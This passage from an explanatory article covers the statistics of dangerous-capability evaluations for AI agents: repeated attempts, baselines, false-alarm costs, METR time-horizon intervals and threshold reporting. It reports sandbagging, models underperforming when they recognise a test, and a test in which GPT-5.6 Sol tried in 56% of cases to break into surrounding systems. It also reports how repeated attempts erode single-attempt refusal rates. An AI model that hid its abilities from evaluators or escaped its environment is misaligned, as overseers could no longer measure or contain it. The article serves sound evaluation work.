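The evaluator therefore always needs 58 times as many runs as the attacker has attempts. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is more than 5,800 failed runs on a single task.

Evaluators should also be cautious about dismissing a success that does not repeat. Suppose an agent succeeds in one of ten runs, then fails all ten reruns. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all ten reruns 60% of the time, so these failures don't show that the first success was a fluke. The evaluator should pool all 20 runs rather than rely only on the reruns. Pooling gives an estimated success rate of about 5%, and at that rate an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time.

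The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, but a single-attempt rate is a poor measure of how well safeguards withstand a persistent attacker.

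A threshold based only on whether success is possible can flag too much. If a null agent with the same budget also succeeds, the task is dangerously easy, but the result is not evidence that the model has a new ability. The budget also has to be realistic, because an attacker may be able to run software thousands of times but carry out only a few laboratory experiments.

### When one failure ends the attempt

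Some attempts cannot be repeated, because a failure alerts the defender, destroys scarce material or goes unnoticed until it is too late. If the agent gets only one try, a high pass@10 is irrelevant. Reliability is even more important in long tasks. If ten steps must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time, and raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the completion rate to 90%.

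Thresholds for automated research depend partly on reliability. Google's highest level for machine learning research requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. An agent that only occasionally completes a researcher's task wouldn't meet this threshold. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher.

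METR's note estimates that measuring the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This agrees with the rule of three, by which 300 tasks without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%. The share of broken tasks would also need to be well below 1%. If it were 2%, even a perfect agent would score 98% and never appear to reach the 99% standard.

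In some fields of research, though, an agent that has one good idea in a hundred can still speed up a laboratory that tests ideas cheaply. Google's lower research level doesn't depend on counting successes. It depends on whether the use of models has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

An agent's low reliability also protects less than it seems to when many people can try. Suppose each attacker gets only one attempt, with a 2% chance of success. One attacker is a small risk, but if 50 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A developer who treats low reliability as a safeguard therefore needs to estimate how many people will try.

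### When the claim is about added risk

To test a claim that a model makes harm more likely, the evaluator has to subtract what people could achieve without it. The right baseline is a person with other tools, who will usually do much better than a null agent. The frameworks differ on which tools to assume. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with tools available in 2021. Google's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with the best AI models of 2023.

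The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose three groups of 100 people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In the first group, 20 succeed with ordinary tools, compared with 30 in the group using an AI model from 2023 and 34 in the group using a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 14 percentage points over ordinary tools, with a 95% interval from 2 to 26. It raises the rate by only 4 points over the older model, with an interval from −9 to 17, which is no evidence of added risk.

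With a fixed baseline, the risk attributed to a new model eventually includes risks that other models already created. A moving baseline avoids this but can hide a gradual increase, because five successive models that each add 4 points add 20 in total without any large jump. Reporting comparisons with both baselines would show readers how much of the risk is new.

Added risk also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model raises the success rate of an attack from 1% to 2% per attempt. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 64%. Over 500 attempts, that chance exceeds 99% with or without the model, so an evaluator who looked only at 500 attempts would miss that the model halves the average number of attempts needed.

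The difference between the agent's success rate and the chance rate is the right measure of added risk, because it counts the extra successes. The chance correction instead estimates how often the agent used a skill. For example, the agent with a corrected score of 44% on the hidden button succeeds only 8 more times per 100 runs than random clicking does.

### Weighing false alarms against missed crossings

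No test avoids both kinds of error, so a developer has to decide how much each one matters. Let P be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing a crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means

P > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once P exceeds about 2%.

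A test with few runs may not bring P that low, even if the model fails every run. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 5% of runs and a safe one 0.1%. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 6.3%, so the developer should strengthen the safeguards even though the model has never succeeded. After 35 failures in a row, that chance would be below 2%.

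With 35 runs, a safe model has a 3.4% chance of succeeding at least once and setting off a false alarm. If a missed crossing were 1,000 times as harmful, the developer would need 94 failures, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 9%. This much precaution is practical only because the floor, a safe model's chance of success on each run, is low. With a floor of 2%, a safe model would set off a false alarm in 51% of 35-run tests.

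Missing a dangerous capability could do far more damage than overreacting to a chance success. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. As a precaution, the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it expects the extra safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. These disruptions are real but reversible, which supports OpenAI's decision in August to act because it could not rule out Critical capability, rather than wait for proof.

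### What METR's intervals mean for a fixed line

Capability estimates can be imprecise. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's note, the error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, but have widened because the test has too few long tasks for current agents. The note's author could not tell whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

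A fixed threshold within that interval would not reliably show whether the model had crossed it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy. That range lies within the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the true horizon has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding eight hours, even though the estimate is under five.

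The interval's upper end is 11 times its lower end, a gap of three and a half doublings. That is about two years of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, or about one year at the faster pace of 2025, when horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. A developer that waits until the whole interval is above the threshold could therefore respond a year or more too late, and one that acts as soon as the upper end reaches the threshold could respond just as much too early.

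More runs of the same tasks would probably not narrow the interval much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that each agent already makes six runs per task. METR computed the interval by resampling, so it reflects how much the estimate would change with an easier or harder selection of tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so a threshold above 16 hours would need a new test.

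A two-hour horizon is also an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of passing a particular two-hour task can be far from even. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task resembles those it always passed, the average understates the risk.

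Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents. A developer can therefore judge more easily whether a new model has clearly overtaken an older one than whether it has crossed an absolute threshold. Even so, METR advises in its note against treating differences of 10% or 20% as important.

### Estimating successes too rare to observe

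Ruling out a rare success takes many runs, so researchers have looked for indirect estimates. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two in 2024.

The milestone method divides a task into stages. If the agent fails a stage, the evaluator completes it, and the agent continues from there. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives an estimate for the whole task. If a task has five stages and the agent passes each 25% of the time, the product is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. In 200 complete runs, the evaluator would most likely see no successes. If the evaluator instead ran 200 stage attempts, 40 at each stage, the estimate would be accurate to within a factor of about three, provided the method's assumptions hold.

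Multiplying per-stage success rates assumes that success at one stage does not depend on how the agent handled the others. Suppose an agent has the right idea in half its runs and then passes each of five stages 50% of the time, but never passes a stage without the idea. If each restart gives it a fresh chance at the idea, the evaluator measures 25% per stage and estimates an overall success rate of 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. In an uninterrupted run, the agent needs the idea only once, so its true success rate is 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or 1.6%, which is 16 times higher. The method also misses agents that reach the goal without passing the chosen milestones. It can overestimate the success rate if the evaluator starts the agent from better work than it would have produced itself.

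In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes several actions at a step and an expert picks the most promising. To account for this help, the evaluator lowers the estimated success rate. If the expert chose among four options, the evaluator divides the estimate by four, as though the agent had one chance in four of making that choice alone. Five such choices multiply the estimate by 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. This correction is too large if other options would also have worked. If two of the four would have led to success each time, the correct factor is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

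Axel Højmark and colleagues tested both methods later in 2024. Both gave less variable estimates than counting successes, but the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many tasks, and the expert method underestimated it even more severely on all tasks. For a threshold about possibility, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, because a precise estimate that is too low can make a hazardous model look safe. Either method may help to find the stage that holds an agent back, but a low estimate should not count as proof that a model is below a threshold.

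### Errors that reruns do not average out

Repeated runs reduce only the errors that vary from run to run, so they don't correct for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Suppose an agent could pass 40% of runs but holds itself to 10% whenever it recognises a test. Ten runs would give an estimate of about 10% with a standard error of 9 points. A thousand runs would reduce the standard error to 1 point, making the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is still about 30 points too low.

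OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on how well the model would have done without it. This bound has to rest on evidence other than the spread between runs, such as the model's results after further training or in conditions it is less likely to recognise as a test. Anthropic's policy likewise warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating testing.

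Weak testing methods can cause the same kind of error without any intent by the model. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the agent makes several attempts and keeps the best, but it thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. Google notes in its framework that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own evaluators do, which is a reason to test conservatively. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects no other group to try significantly harder than Google does, so its own progress is useful evidence.

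### What a threshold report should state

Readers can judge the role of chance only if they know how many attempts the agent made. In another evaluation, OpenAI tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but *Path to Astra* does not report the number of tests. Zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 14%, and zero out of 300 with only 1%.

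For example, a report on a test with 20 dangerous tasks might include:

- **Attempts:** the agent made 50 runs of each task, with the stated tools, time limit and spending limit. The report also gives any preliminary runs and retries.
- **Per-task results:** the number of passes on each task, since five passes on one task mean something different from one pass on each of five.
- **Floor:** a null agent passes at most 0.01% of runs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failed null runs per task. For a claim about added risk, the report also gives the results of people with existing tools.
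- **Interval:** the uncertainty for these tasks, a separate estimate for new tasks of the same kind, and a margin for weak testing or sandbagging.
- **Decision rule:** no successes means that the model is below the threshold on this test. Success on one or two tasks leads to stronger safeguards while testing continues. Success on three or more means that the model has crossed the threshold.

The evaluator can check the rule's error rates before testing the model:

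| Agent | No successes | Success on one or two tasks | Success on three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant skill, passes 0.01% of runs by luck | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Passes 2% of runs on five tasks and none on the others | 0.6% | 25% | 74% |

The middle outcome catches a quarter of the evaluations in which an agent with a rare but real ability would otherwise have stayed below the threshold, but it also leads to temporary safeguards for about one unskilled agent in ten. The rule would not work with a floor of 0.1%, because an unskilled agent would then pass at least one of the 1,000 runs 63% of the time.

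Fixing the rule in advance prevents a developer from dismissing a success as luck after seeing which model produced it. It also answers part of Anthropic's objection to predefined tests, because a developer can replace outdated tasks as risks change and still commit beforehand to the number of runs, the counting rule and the error rates it will accept. If the developer's experts later overrule the result, as OpenAI's reliance on holistic judgement allows, the report should give both the result under the rule and the experts' reasons for overruling it.
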